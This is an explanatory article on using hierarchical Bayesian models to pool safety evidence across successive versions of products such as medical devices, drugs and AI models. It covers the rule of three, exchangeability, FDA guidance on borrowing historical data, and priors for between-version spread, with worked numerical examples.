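# Pooling safety evidence across model versions with hierarchical models and class-level signals

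## Why safety evidence is shared between versions

Pooling safety evidence across versions means using evidence from earlier releases of a product to help judge the safety of the current one. A *version* is one released state of the product, such as a generation of a medical device, a year's vaccine formula, or an AI model as its developer deployed it. A *lineage* is a series of versions from one developer, each built from or modelled on the one before. Statisticians speak of *borrowing* when data on earlier versions influence the estimate for the current one. The main reason to borrow is that rare harms can take years to come to light, and by then the developer may have replaced the version that caused them.

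AI developers replace their products unusually fast. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* list gives Claude Opus 4.1 a retirement date of 5 August 2026, exactly a year after its release according to endoflife.date, a website that tracks software lifetimes. Anthropic released five newer Opus versions in between. Claude Fable went through three versions between June and November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat lasted just over five months, from 3 March to 10 August 2026, according to endoflife.date. OpenAI may retire preview models even sooner, with about two weeks' notice. Retirement also makes it harder to gather more evidence about a model, and Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access to old models among the downsides of its retirement policy.

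Harms from medicines often surface more slowly than that. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 cancer drugs to which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave early approval between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a new warning, and the first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, for drugs launched after 1960, a median of four years passed before the first report of an adverse reaction and ten before the first withdrawal. Neither group is typical, since the cancer drugs were approved on the basis of small, short trials and the second study included only drugs that were later withdrawn.

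Measuring by calendar time probably also makes the comparison look worse for AI than it is, because a popular model can handle billions of requests in its short life. But heavy use produces safety evidence only if someone looks for harm. Among the cancer drugs whose approval conditions called for safety analyses, 12 of 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 others. Mooghali and colleagues take this as a hint that active surveillance finds more harm.

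### What a clean record is worth

Before release, an assessor may have only tests in which nothing went wrong. Under the *rule of three*, if a harm occurred in none of n trials, the assessor can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n. For a thousand trials, that upper bound is about 0.3%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons, taking it from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. If the harm has probability p in each trial, a single trial passes without it with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The bound is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

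(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well for n above 30, and even at n = 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the record, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gall bladder operations that had reported no major blood vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. One report had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for appendicitis, which Eypasch and colleagues thought premature or even irresponsible on the strength of a single study. Drug safety staff now use the same arithmetic as a matter of regulation, according to *Exploring the scientific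 underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A reaction that no trial participant had may end up with an official frequency higher than its real one, simply because the trials were small.

For a product with many users, a bound of 0.3% is weak reassurance because it allows up to 3,000 harmful responses per million requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a harmful response. Those trials would also have to be independent and resemble real use, and a fixed set of test prompts may not meet those conditions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that responds safely throughout a small beta test and then reveals dangerous information somewhere in billions of requests.

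Some researchers try to learn more from tests on a single version. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to bring out the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the worst queries to up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of harmful outputs that a "safe" model rarely produces by using a deliberately unsafe variant, which requires access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also addresses the problem that direct testing is too coarse for severe and rare behaviour. Borrowing instead adds trials already run on another model, which may or may not be similar enough.

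### Three ways to combine versions

Suppose a developer has released three versions, and each has passed 1,000 trials without an event. If all three have exactly the same event rate, the trials can be counted as 3,000 trials of one product, and the upper bound on the newest version's rate falls to 0.1%. If the versions are unrelated, the 2,000 trials of the older two are irrelevant and the bound stays at 0.3%. It is hard to tell from these records which bound is right, because three versions with different but low rates would also tend to pass all their trials. The choice therefore has to be based largely on knowledge about the products.

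*Complete pooling* treats all versions as the same, and *no pooling* treats them as unrelated. *Partial pooling* falls between the two. It gives each version its own rate but uses the data on all versions to estimate each one. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, compares the three by the spread of the true rates. Complete pooling corresponds to a spread of zero and no pooling to an infinite one. Partial pooling estimates the spread, usually with a hierarchical model, in which all the rates come from a common distribution.

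The tutorial's example estimates the hit rates of 18 baseball players from 45 turns at bat each in the 1970 season, then compares the estimates with the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente got a hit in 18 of his 45 turns, so no pooling estimates his rate as 0.40. Complete pooling gives every player the same estimate, about 0.27. Over the rest of the season Clemente hit at 0.346, between the two estimates. Max Alvis, at the bottom of the list with 7 hits (0.156), went on to hit at 0.20, also between his two estimates.

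The result was less neat for some players, such as Jay Johnstone, who started at 0.333 and then fell to 0.222, below the group average. But with records this short, even crude pooling beat using each record alone for 13 of the 18 players, whose later averages were closer to the group average than to their own averages over the first 45 turns. The five exceptions were Clemente, Alvis, Ken Berry (0.311, then 0.301), Ron Swaboda and Ellie Rodriguez.

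However, the group average was least accurate for Clemente, who really was exceptional. In safety work, the exceptional version may be the dangerous one, and complete pooling can hide it. A new version with a true event rate of 0.2% has about a 14% chance of passing 1,000 trials without an event. If it passes, completely pooling its results with those of two predecessors that also passed gives an upper bound of 0.1%, half the true rate.

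The drawbacks of no pooling are greatest when the new version has little or no data. The textbook *Bayes Rules!*, in its chapter *Hierarchical Models are Exciting*, follows 36 runners in their fifties and sixties through repeated entries in a ten-mile race. Separate models for each runner can't predict anything about a 37th. They also predict that one runner, who happened to get faster over five races, will keep getting faster at 62, although nearly all the others slowed down. Complete pooling also fails on these data. When one model is fitted to all 252 results, ageing appears to add only 0.27 minutes a year to race times, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero, because the large differences between runners obscure the change within each of them.

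### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Partial pooling usually combines old evidence with new using Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and updates that distribution as data arrive. FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) explains the terms with a small example in which θ (theta) is the rate of a serious adverse event.

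The *prior* is the distribution for θ before the new data. In the example it favours low rates, but it leaves a probability of 0.38 that θ exceeds 0.4. Then a trial finds one adverse event in ten patients. The *likelihood* is the probability of that result at each possible value of θ. If θ were 0.1, exactly one event in ten patients would turn up about 39% of the time; if θ were 0.5, about 1% of the time. *Bayes' theorem* multiplies the two:

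P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) × P(θ)

Rescaling the product so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, the distribution for θ after the data. The probability that θ exceeds 0.4 has fallen from 0.38 to 0.04.

A different prior would have changed little here. A uniform prior, which treats all values of θ as equally likely, gives a probability of 0.60 that θ exceeds 0.4, and the same ten patients lower it to about 0.03. Ten patients are enough because the result would be so unlikely if θ were high. Rare harms are harder to assess. A version with a harm rate of 0.1% passes 1,000 trials without an event 37% of the time, and a version with a rate of one in a million nearly always does, so a clean record is only weak evidence for the lower rate. The conclusion then depends heavily on the prior, so it matters a great deal where the prior came from.

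With a uniform prior on the failure rate and 1,000 clean trials, 95% of the posterior lies below about 0.3%, matching the rule of three. An assessor could use that posterior as the prior for the next version, in the spirit of the FDA's remark that today's posterior becomes tomorrow's prior. After three versions with 1,000 clean trials each, the bound would be about 0.1%. But this amounts to complete pooling, because each update treats the new trials as further trials of the same product.

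The FDA has device makers justify treating old and new data as *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that nobody could say in advance which will show the higher rate. In an example with two earlier studies and a new one, it warns against simply pooling the patients, because the studies' success rates may differ. The rates are still related, so the earlier patients give some information about the new study, though less than the same number of new patients would.

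### Reassurance and warning

People share evidence between versions to reassure or to warn. If the predecessor was safe, the new version probably is too, and the FDA accepts this reasoning for some devices after minor modifications. A device typically works physically and in one place in the body, so results from earlier generations can sometimes predict its effects, and good prior information may justify a smaller or shorter trial. If a related version caused harm, the new one may too. Drug regulators apply this reasoning when they put the same warning on every drug in a class.

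Both inferences assume that the versions are alike in whatever produces the harm. If that assumption is wrong, false reassurance can expose users to an unsafe version that was tested too little, while a false warning may keep people from a product that would have helped them. Reassurance comes from trials without harm, and halving the upper bound on the harm rate takes twice as many of them. A single well-documented case, however, can show that a harm is possible, though it may not show whether the other versions share its cause.

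Borrowing evidence can also reduce false alarms. The FDA describes work by the statistician DuMouchel on a very large table of adverse events by drug, where some drug-event pairs will look alarming by chance. A hierarchical model smooths the estimates, so fewer of these pairs are mistaken for real signals. The agency was unsure whether the approach would be as useful for reports on medical devices.

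If two predecessors with clean records lower the estimated risk for a new version, a predecessor with a bad record ought to raise it. The FDA asks for unfavourable earlier studies along with favourable ones, since a prior built only from good results is biased. Without a rule like this, a developer could cite earlier versions when their records are good and treat the next model as unrelated when they are bad.

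The methods for both uses come mainly from medicine, where makers and regulators of devices, vaccines and drugs have long had to judge new products before long-term data existed, and where later follow-up has shown how some of those judgements turned out. Regulators are still working on the problem. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods covers borrowing from historical and external data, according to the statistical consultancy Berry Consultants.

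## Judging whether an earlier version is similar enough

An assessor can borrow evidence from an earlier version if the two versions are exchangeable, which requires only that nobody can say in advance which has the higher harm rate. Requiring the versions to be identical would rule out all borrowing, because successive versions always differ.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, give the formal definition. If θ₁, …, θₖ are the true rates of k versions, the rates are exchangeable when their joint probability distribution stays the same however one shuffles the labels:

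p(θ₁, …, θₖ) = p(θ_π(1), …, θ_π(k)) for every reordering π

If three versions are exchangeable, all six possible rankings from safest to most harmful are equally likely, so the newest version has a one in three chance of being the most harmful. An assessor who puts that chance at one in two does not believe that the versions are exchangeable.

In its 2026 draft guidance, the FDA explains that values are exchangeable if seeing them without their labels would not help someone guess which label belongs to which value. Suppose two old versions are nearly the same and the developer has redesigned the third so thoroughly that its rate could be far higher or far lower. The three are not exchangeable, even though nobody can predict the direction of the change, because anyone shown rates of 5%, 5.2% and 20% would guess that the 20% belongs to the redesign.

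Exchangeability does not require groups to be identical, though critics have sometimes read it that way. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable because records showed that schools differ widely. Andrew Gelman, in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), replies that Kempthorne confused "exchangeable" with "identical", and that known differences between schools can go into the model.

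Exchangeability also depends on what the assessor knows, which makes it easy to claim out of ignorance. One commenter on Gelman's post gave the example of a trial picked from a large database. Someone who knows nothing else about the trial can treat it as exchangeable with every other trial in the database, but someone who learns that it is a mid-stage trial should compare it only with other mid-stage trials. Similarly, an assessor who never asked what changed between two model versions can't predict the direction of the difference, and so could call them exchangeable.

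### The FDA's three-expert test

Under the FDA's 2010 guidance on devices, three groups of experts judge whether a new trial is exchangeable with past ones. In the guidance's example, two past trials had adverse event rates of 0.05 and 0.07. A new trial is exchangeable with them if the experts find no information suggesting that its rate will fall below 0.05, between the two, or above 0.07.

Clinicians comparing the trials should be satisfied that the old ones were similar enough to the new one in design and execution, and should have no reason to expect the results to differ in a particular direction. If a surgeon expects fewer complications in the new trial because the operating teams have had more practice, the old trials are not similar enough.

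Engineers compare the products. The manufacturer may have changed the design or production process, as long as the engineers don't expect the changes to alter performance significantly on the outcome in question. They judge the size of any difference, whether better or worse, so they should catch a thorough redesign that would pass the clinicians' check.

Statisticians then have to agree on a model, which they develop with the other two groups. Trials that fail the first step may still be usable, because a model can sometimes adjust for a known, systematic difference and make them exchangeable. The FDA wants the manufacturer to discuss the choice of earlier data with the agency's clinical, engineering and statistical reviewers before the new trial begins.

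The engineers' question is easier to answer for devices than for many other products, because devices tend to change in small steps and their effects are usually physical and local. An engineer therefore has a fair chance of tracing a changed part to the outcomes it could affect. This is harder for a drug that circulates through the whole body. Devices keep this advantage only while the modifications are minor, and the judgement that they were minor went badly wrong for some hip implants.

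Even an unchanged device can perform differently from one hospital to the next. The FDA attributes this to differences in physicians' training, technique and experience with the device, among other things. Clinicians as well as engineers therefore need to agree that an earlier version is similar enough.

### Exchangeable patients and exchangeable trials

The test applies to whole trials, and exchangeability of trials is a weaker claim than exchangeability of patients. Patients within one trial are exchangeable if their enrollment order has no bearing on their outcomes. The FDA warns against simply pooling patients from different trials because it considers them rarely exchangeable. An assessor can usually defend only the weaker claim that the trials' underlying rates are exchangeable.

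When only the rates are exchangeable, two earlier versions with a million tests each still provide just two examples of what a version's rate can be. More tests on those two would make the estimates of their own rates more precise, but would add little information about how far a third version's rate might be from theirs.

The FDA suggests thinking of exchangeable trials as a representative sample from a larger population of trials. This doesn't describe a model lineage well, because developers build each version from the last. Higgins and colleagues see a similar problem in medical research, where investigators design new studies in the light of old ones, and they call it a misinterpretation to treat the studies as random draws. They see exchangeability as a judgement that the underlying effects are similar and that nobody can tell them apart in advance, which doesn't require random sampling.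 The method can therefore be used for lineages, but its validity depends entirely on the quality of that judgement.

### Pocock's conditions and their successors

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed a checklist for a narrower problem: when may researchers add control patients from an earlier trial, who received the standard treatment, to the control group of a new one? Harton, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting*, reproduce the six conditions, which come to this:

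1. The earlier patients received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same as the new controls.
2. They took part in a recent clinical study with the same eligibility requirements.
3. The investigators evaluated the treatment by the same methods.
4. Important patient characteristics had a similar distribution in both groups.
5. The same organisation ran both studies, with largely the same investigators.
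6. There is no other reason to expect the two control groups to have different results.

The sixth condition is close to exchangeability itself, and the other five cover the ways Pocock expected exchangeability to fail. Gore (1981), in *Assessing Clinical Trials*, explained the reasons for some of these conditions to doctors. The earlier study must be recent because diseases and responses to treatment can change over time. It must be a trial because patients tend to do better in trials than in ordinary care.

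Pocock's evidence that strictness was needed came from 19 pairs of consecutive trials in which the second trial reused a treatment from the first. Gore reports that in four pairs, survival on that treatment differed at the 2% significance level, when chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference in 19. A statistical check can detect a difference this large once the new data are in, but Gore warned that failing to find a bias does not prove there is none. The problem is worse for successive versions of a product, because any change in the product adds to this background variation.

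Few real data sets meet all six conditions. Harton and colleagues checked electronic health records, a popular source of extra control patients, against them. Such records fail the fifth condition by definition. They can fail the third even for an outcome as clear-cut as death, because some record systems capture as few as 30% of deaths. Regulators still accept imperfect comparisons when the alternatives are poor. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) reports 45 approvals between 2000 and 2019, outside cancer and some other fields, in which the FDA accepted control data from outside the trial. Only 11% used an earlier clinical study, the source Pocock had in mind. The most common source, at 44%, was retrospective data on the natural course of the disease, such as old patient records. Most of the approved products were for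 rare diseases.

In *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (2020), Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues therefore replaced the pass-or-fail conditions with questions about how the studies differ and by how much. Depending on the answers, an analyst may adjust for the differences, give the old data less weight, or discard it. Hatswell and colleagues consider simply merging the two data sets acceptable only when both come from essentially the same study.

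The FDA takes a similarly graded approach in its draft of January 2026. The 2010 guidance was about devices, whereas the draft, according to the Federal Register (2026), covers drugs and biological products. It treats the relevance of old data as a matter of degree and names several factors that may affect it:

- how closely the old trial's question matches the new one's, including the patients, the outcome, the treatment conditions and the handling of complications such as patients switching drugs midway
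- any differences in how investigators measured or assessed the outcome
- how recent the data are
- important changes since then, for example in the other medicines that patients usually take

This list no longer includes Pocock's requirement that the organisation and investigators be the same. In 2010 the FDA had already relaxed that requirement to a feature that may help in some circumstances.

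An assessor of AI models could similarly ask whether the test prompts, the definition of a harmful answer, the grading method and the surrounding safety filters have stayed the same. If the developer changed the grader along with the model, either change might explain a fall in the measured harm rate.

The FDA considers the design of the old study as well as its relevance. It regards borrowing a randomised comparison as safer than borrowing the result of a single group. For example, if better nursing lowered the death rate in both arms of an old trial, the difference between the arms may still apply to a new trial even if neither death rate does.

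### One outcome at a time

In the 2010 test, engineers have to vouch for a device's performance only on the outcome of interest. An assessor therefore has to judge similarity separately for each harm the safety case covers. Suppose a manufacturer puts a new coating on a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, but doesn't change the metal frame. Data from the old stent may be a good guide to how often the new one's frame will break but nearly useless for predicting allergic reactions.

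Sometimes the old data cover only one outcome. Hatswell and colleagues tested their questions on cetuximab, a drug for advanced bowel cancer. Its main trial had 329 patients in 11 centres and compared the drug alone with the drug plus chemotherapy, so it could not show how cetuximab compared with standard care. Other researchers later searched patient notes at the three largest centres and found 66 patients who had received standard care. Those data included only overall survival, so they could not be used to compare the treatments directly on tumour response, the trial's primary outcome, or on the time until the disease got worse.

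Whether AI models can be divided up in this way is an empirical question. Retraining a model to refuse one kind of request may also change its answers to requests involving other harms, and then the old evidence on those harms is in doubt too.

### Adjusting for known differences

When the experts find a systematic difference, they may be able to correct for it. Suppose the control patients in a new trial are healthier than those in the old one. The two groups are not exchangeable, but they may be after adjusting for health. The FDA calls this exchangeability conditioned on covariates, which are characteristics, such as age, that can affect the outcome. Without the adjustment, the result can be biased, as *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data* (2026) also stresses.

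The adjustment usually requires data on individual patients because published averages may not be enough. In an invented example, an old trial reports an adverse event rate of 6% in patients with an average age of 70. The new trial's patients average 60, and among them the rate rises by one percentage point per decade of age. Applying that slope to the old result gives an expected rate of 5% at age 60. But if the rate in the old trial rose by three points per decade, the expected rate would be 3%. The analyst cannot determine the old trial's slope from its published average, and so has to assume, without being able to test it, that age had the same effect in both trials.

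Individual records also allow more selective methods. Harton and colleagues use each outside patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that such a patient would be in the trial, and give more weight to patients who closely resemble the trial's own. Matching is stricter and discards old patients who have no counterpart in the new study, along with any information they held. Neither method can correct for unrecorded differences.

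### When the direction of change is predictable

In many lineages, an informed observer can predict the direction of at least some differences. The FDA gives the example of a cancer drug that targets a particular molecule. Doctors expect the drug to work better in patients whose tumours carry the molecule, so one ordering of the effects is more likely than the other, and plain exchangeability fails. It also fails if each AI model is more capable than the last and capability makes some harm more likely.

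One remedy is to put the predictable part into the model. For a series of versions, the simplest form is

logit(θᵢ) = a + b·xᵢ + uᵢ

Here xᵢ measures the capability of version i, b is the effect of capability on the harm rate, and uᵢ is the residual that capability does not explain. The logit, log(θ/(1 − θ)), keeps the predicted rates between 0 and 1. The assessor now only has to believe that the residuals uᵢ are exchangeable, not the rates themselves. Higgins and colleagues call this partial exchangeability.

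Leaving out the trend can cause large prediction errors. Suppose three versions, each more capable than the last by the same amount, have harm rates of 1%, 2% and 4%. A model that treats the rates as exchangeable ignores their order, so its central prediction for a fourth version is about 2%, while the model with a trend predicts about 8%. In the discussion under *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, Gelman remarks that plain exchangeability amounts to setting a predictor's coefficient, here b, to exactly zero, which is almost never true. For safety, the error matters most when the trend is upward, because borrowing from earlier versions then makes the new version look safer than it is.

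The FDA describes two other remedies. If analysts suspect a bias, or have reliable evidence of its size, they can add a term for the expected gap between old and new results. If they understand the process well enough, they can calculate what the new result should be. For instance, if a trial mixes two populations already studied separately, they can combine the earlier results in proportion to the mix.

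A trend estimated from three or four versions is fragile, however, like the one fitted to the runner who got faster over five races. Capability may also push the harm rate up while better safety training pushes it down, and an assessor who cannot say which effect will be larger faces the same problem as with the thorough redesign. Another commenter on Gelman's post noted more generally that any model that learns from the past has to assume something stays the same. The trend model assumes that b does, even for a new version more capable than any of those used to estimate it.

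## Building the hierarchical model

An assessor who judges several versions to be exchangeable still has to decide how much the old data should move the estimate for the new one. A hierarchical model calculates this amount, which depends mostly on the between-version spread τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true harm rates across versions.

In its simplest form the model has two levels:

yᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, sᵢ²)

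θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here θᵢ is the true harm rate of version i, and yᵢ is the rate observed in its trial. The first line describes sampling error, which scatters yᵢ around θᵢ with variance sᵢ². The second line describes real differences between versions, whose true rates scatter around a lineage average μ with variance τ². A larger trial reduces sᵢ² but doesn't affect τ², because the differences are in the products themselves.

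An invented device has two earlier generations, each tested on 400 patients. The first had 20 adverse events (5%) and the second had 28 (7%). A trial of the new generation has 4 events in 100 patients (4%). A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p) per patient. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use the average of the two old rates, 6%, for all three trials, which gives 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564 per patient. Dividing by the number of patients gives s² = 0.000141 for each old trial and 0.000564 for the new one.

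### The prior for a new version

An observed rate can differ from μ for two reasons, sampling error and a real difference between versions, so its variance around μ is sᵢ² + τ². If the assessor starts with no opinion about μ, the best estimate of it is an average of the old rates, each weighted by 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). The variance of that estimate is

Var(μ) = 1 / Σ [1/(sᵢ² + τ²)]

The new version's true rate will also differ from μ, with variance τ². The prior for the new version is therefore centred on the estimate of μ and has variance

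V = τ² + Var(μ)

Trial statisticians call this a meta-analytic-predictive prior. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes its usual purpose as replacing some of the control patients in a new trial with information from older trials.

Suppose τ is 0.02, so generations typically differ from the lineage average by about two percentage points. Each old rate then has a variance of 0.000541 around μ. Pooling them gives an estimate of 6% for μ, with a variance of 0.00027. Adding τ² gives V = 0.00067, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points.

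Dividing the variance per patient by V gives the prior's *effective sample size*, which is 0.0564/0.00067, or about 84. The 800 old patients therefore provide as much information as about 84 patients treated with the new device. The FDA's formula, n × V₁/V₂, compares the new trial's variance without borrowing (V₁) and with it (V₂). For this trial of 100 patients, it gives 184, so 84 are borrowed.

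The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean m and the new rate y, each weighted by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance:

posterior mean = (m/V + y/s²) / (1/V + 1/s²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/V + 1/s²)

Measured in patients, the new trial's 4% gets a weight of 100 and the prior's 6% gets a weight of 84. The combined estimate is 4.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Statisticians call this pull towards the group average *shrinkage*, and here it moves the estimate 46% of the way from 4% to 6%.

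If τ is only 0.005, the same 800 patients give about as much information as 520 new ones, and the estimate moves 84% of the way, to 5.7%. The table compares both results with no pooling and complete pooling. Its last column gives the probability that the new generation's true rate is above an illustrative limit of 8%.

| Model | Old patients' worth in new patients | Estimate | Standard deviation | Probability that the rate exceeds 8% |
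|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0 | 4.0% | 2.4 points | 4.6% |
| τ = 0.02 | 84 | 4.9% | 1.8 points | 3.9% |
| τ = 0.005 | about 520 | 5.7% | 1.0 points | 0.7% |
| Complete pooling | 800 | 5.8% | 0.8 points | 0.2% |

More borrowing raises the estimated harm rate in this example because the predecessors did worse than the new generation. But it also makes the assessor more confident that the rate is below 8%. If the limit is 8%, borrowing therefore strengthens the case for the device, though an assessor who looked only at the estimates would conclude the opposite.

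With τ fixed in advance, the amount borrowed doesn't depend on the new trial's results. If 15 of the 100 new patients had an event, the old data would still count as 84 patients and would pull the estimate down from 15% to 10.9%. The FDA describes hierarchical models as borrowing less when new results differ from old ones. They do this only if they estimate τ along with the other parameters, so that a surprising new rate counts as evidence that the versions differ widely.

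### The ceiling on borrowing

Suppose the maker had unlimited data on J earlier generations. Sampling error would vanish, and Var(μ) would fall to τ²/J. The prior variance would then be

V = τ²(1 + 1/J)

It cannot go any lower. Knowing the old rates exactly still leaves the assessor unsure how far the new one will be from them.

For τ = 0.02 and two earlier generations, the minimum variance is 0.0006, equivalent to 94 new patients. The first 800 old patients were equivalent to 84 new ones, so unlimited further patients on the same two devices would add only about ten. Adding generations raises the maximum slowly, to 118 patients with five and 141 with an infinite number. With only one earlier generation, the maximum is about 70. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* gives the variance for that case as 2τ² + σ², where σ² is the old study's sampling variance.

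If the maker could find records on another 800 patients, they would add more to the effective sample size if they covered further device generations. Another 400 patients on each of the same two generations would raise it from 84 to 89, while 400 on each of two further generations would raise it to 105.

The ceiling matters less when τ is small. At τ = 0.005, it is about 1,500 patients for two generations, well above the 520 that the existing data provide, so larger old trials would still help. An AI developer with logs of billions of requests is more likely to be near the ceiling, at least for harms common enough to count. More logs from the same retired models would then add little to the assessment of the next model.

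### Choosing a prior for the spread

The choice between τ = 0.02 and τ = 0.005 changed the value of the old data sixfold, but the data give little reason to prefer either value. The old rates differ by two points, and sampling error alone would produce differences with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The observed pair of rates is only about 1.2 times as probable under τ = 0.005 as under τ = 0.02. Including the new generation's 4% raises the ratio to about 1.4.

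Larger trials would not solve this. Even if the maker knew that the two true rates were exactly 5% and 7%, it would have only one difference from which to estimate the standard deviation τ, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6 to 45 percentage points. Adding a third version with a true rate of exactly 4% would narrow the interval to 0.8–9.6 points, still too wide to determine how much to borrow.

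The assessor therefore also needs a prior for τ, and with two or three versions that prior largely determines the result. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* considers the extreme case of borrowing from one earlier study and concludes that the prior for τ then has to be especially well founded. But priors built from so few studies have heavy tails, meaning that they leave some probability for rates far from the old ones, so a very different new result can override them.

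Even a vague prior for τ affects how much the model borrows from old data. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) examines a small drug trial designed to borrow placebo results from eight earlier trials. It warns that the popular uniform priors with a high upper limit in effect discard the old data, because they put so much probability on unrealistically large spreads. In the device example, updating a uniform prior for τ between 0 and 1 with the two old rates leaves about 65% of the probability above τ = 0.05, where the 800 old patients are worth fewer than 15 new ones.

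Discarding old data is not always the cautious option, either. In the example, doing so would leave the estimate near 4%, although both earlier generations did worse.

The FDA's advice on priors for the variability between studies has shifted somewhat. Its 2010 guidance says that a non-informative prior may be used because there is ordinarily no good information about this variability. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) cautions that when the data contain little information about a parameter, a vague prior can give weight to values known to be unlikely and have a large effect on the estimates. This caution applies to a model of only two or three versions, because they provide little information about the spread between versions.

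The 2010 guidance also describes a check on whether the prior is too favourable. Before the new trial, the maker uses the old evidence alone to calculate the probability that its claim is true. The FDA recommends that this probability be lower than the probability required for success. If the claim is that the new device's event rate is below 8%, the probability is 78% with τ = 0.02 and 97% with τ = 0.005. If success required 95%, the second prior would meet the threshold without any data from the new trial. The second prior also fails another of the agency's checks, because it borrows more patients than the new trial contains.

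To correct this, the FDA suggests giving the prior for the variance a higher mean, or setting a minimum for the variance and raising it until the claim's prior probability is acceptable. In the example, a minimum τ of about 1.1 points would bring the probability down to 90%. The agency says these methods can work with three or more studies, counting the new one. With only two, the prior for the variance may also have to be fairly precise. Such a minimum reflects the regulator's caution more than anyone's beliefs about the products, so it seems sensible to report the results for several values of τ. The FDA may ask for this sensitivity analysis.

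It also recommends a minimum amount of new data, partly so that the assumptions can be checked. One check calculates how often the model would produce a gap as large as the one between the new study's rate and the nearest old rate. In the example, that gap is one point and the old rates are two points apart, so there is no sign that the assumptions are wrong. With so few versions, though, the check would detect only a large departure from them.

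### Adding a trend

An assessor who expects rates to rise or fall along the lineage can add the trend term b·xᵢ, introduced earlier, to the second level of the model:

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ + b·xᵢ, τ²)

In the device example, xᵢ can be the generation number. A line through the two old rates, 5% and 7%, predicts 9% for the third generation. But this prediction is twice the second rate minus the first, so its variance is 4 + 1 = 5 times that of a single old rate. Adding τ² for the new generation's own deviation brings the prior's standard deviation to 5.6 percentage points. The 800 old patients now provide only as much information as 18 new ones, and the final estimate is 4.8%, close to the 4.9% without a trend despite the much higher prediction.

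The line also passes through both points, leaving no scatter from which to estimate τ. The trend in such a short lineage therefore has to come largely from outside knowledge. Estimating a trend is easier when the predictor also varies within each trial. The FDA describes a planned trial of a multiple sclerosis drug in children in which the model used the relationship between age and relapse rate to make adult data more relevant.

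Adding a term for an expected gap loses less information than fitting a slope. Suppose engineers expect a redesign to add one percentage point to the event rate, give or take one point. The prior mean for the new generation rises from 6% to 7%, and the prior variance increases by 0.0001. The old data still provide as much information as about 73 patients, and the estimate becomes 5.3%.

### Rare events

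The normal model works reasonably well for rates around 5%, but it fails for rare harms. A version with no events in 1,000 trials has an observed rate of zero, and putting p = 0 into p(1 − p) gives a variance of zero, which would mean the harm is certain never to happen. A normal distribution also allows negative rates, and a spread of two percentage points is too large for a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

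One remedy is to model the event count directly and let the log-odds of harm vary between versions:

yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

logit(θᵢ) ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here yᵢ is the number of events in nᵢ trials. When events are rare or the trials are measured in time or usage, a Poisson model does nearly the same job:

yᵢ ~ Poisson(nᵢλᵢ)

log(λᵢ) ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The event rate λᵢ is now measured per patient-year or per million requests, for example. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* uses the logs of such rates and builds priors for them from historical trials. In both models, observing no events makes high rates unlikely but doesn't rule out low ones.

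The spread τ now describes ratios of odds. At a rate of 6%, a spread of two percentage points corresponds to a τ of about 0.35 on the log-odds scale, so a version one standard deviation above average has about 1.4 times the average odds of harm. The prior in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* put most of its probability on values of τ below 2, which is a generous limit because at τ = 2 one standard deviation multiplies the odds by more than seven.

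On this scale the ceiling is easiest to express in events, because the variance of an estimated log rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of events. With τ = 0.35 and two predecessors, borrowing can never add more information than about 5.4 events on the new version would. At a harm rate of 6%, that many events would take about 90 patients, close to the earlier ceiling of 94. For a harm that occurs once in a million requests, they would take about 5.4 million requests, far more than most new models are tested on before release.

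Borrowing could be most useful for rare harms, but only if the earlier versions produced enough events to estimate how often those harms occur. If they produced none, the data put an upper limit on μ but no lower one, and the result also depends on the prior for μ.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation
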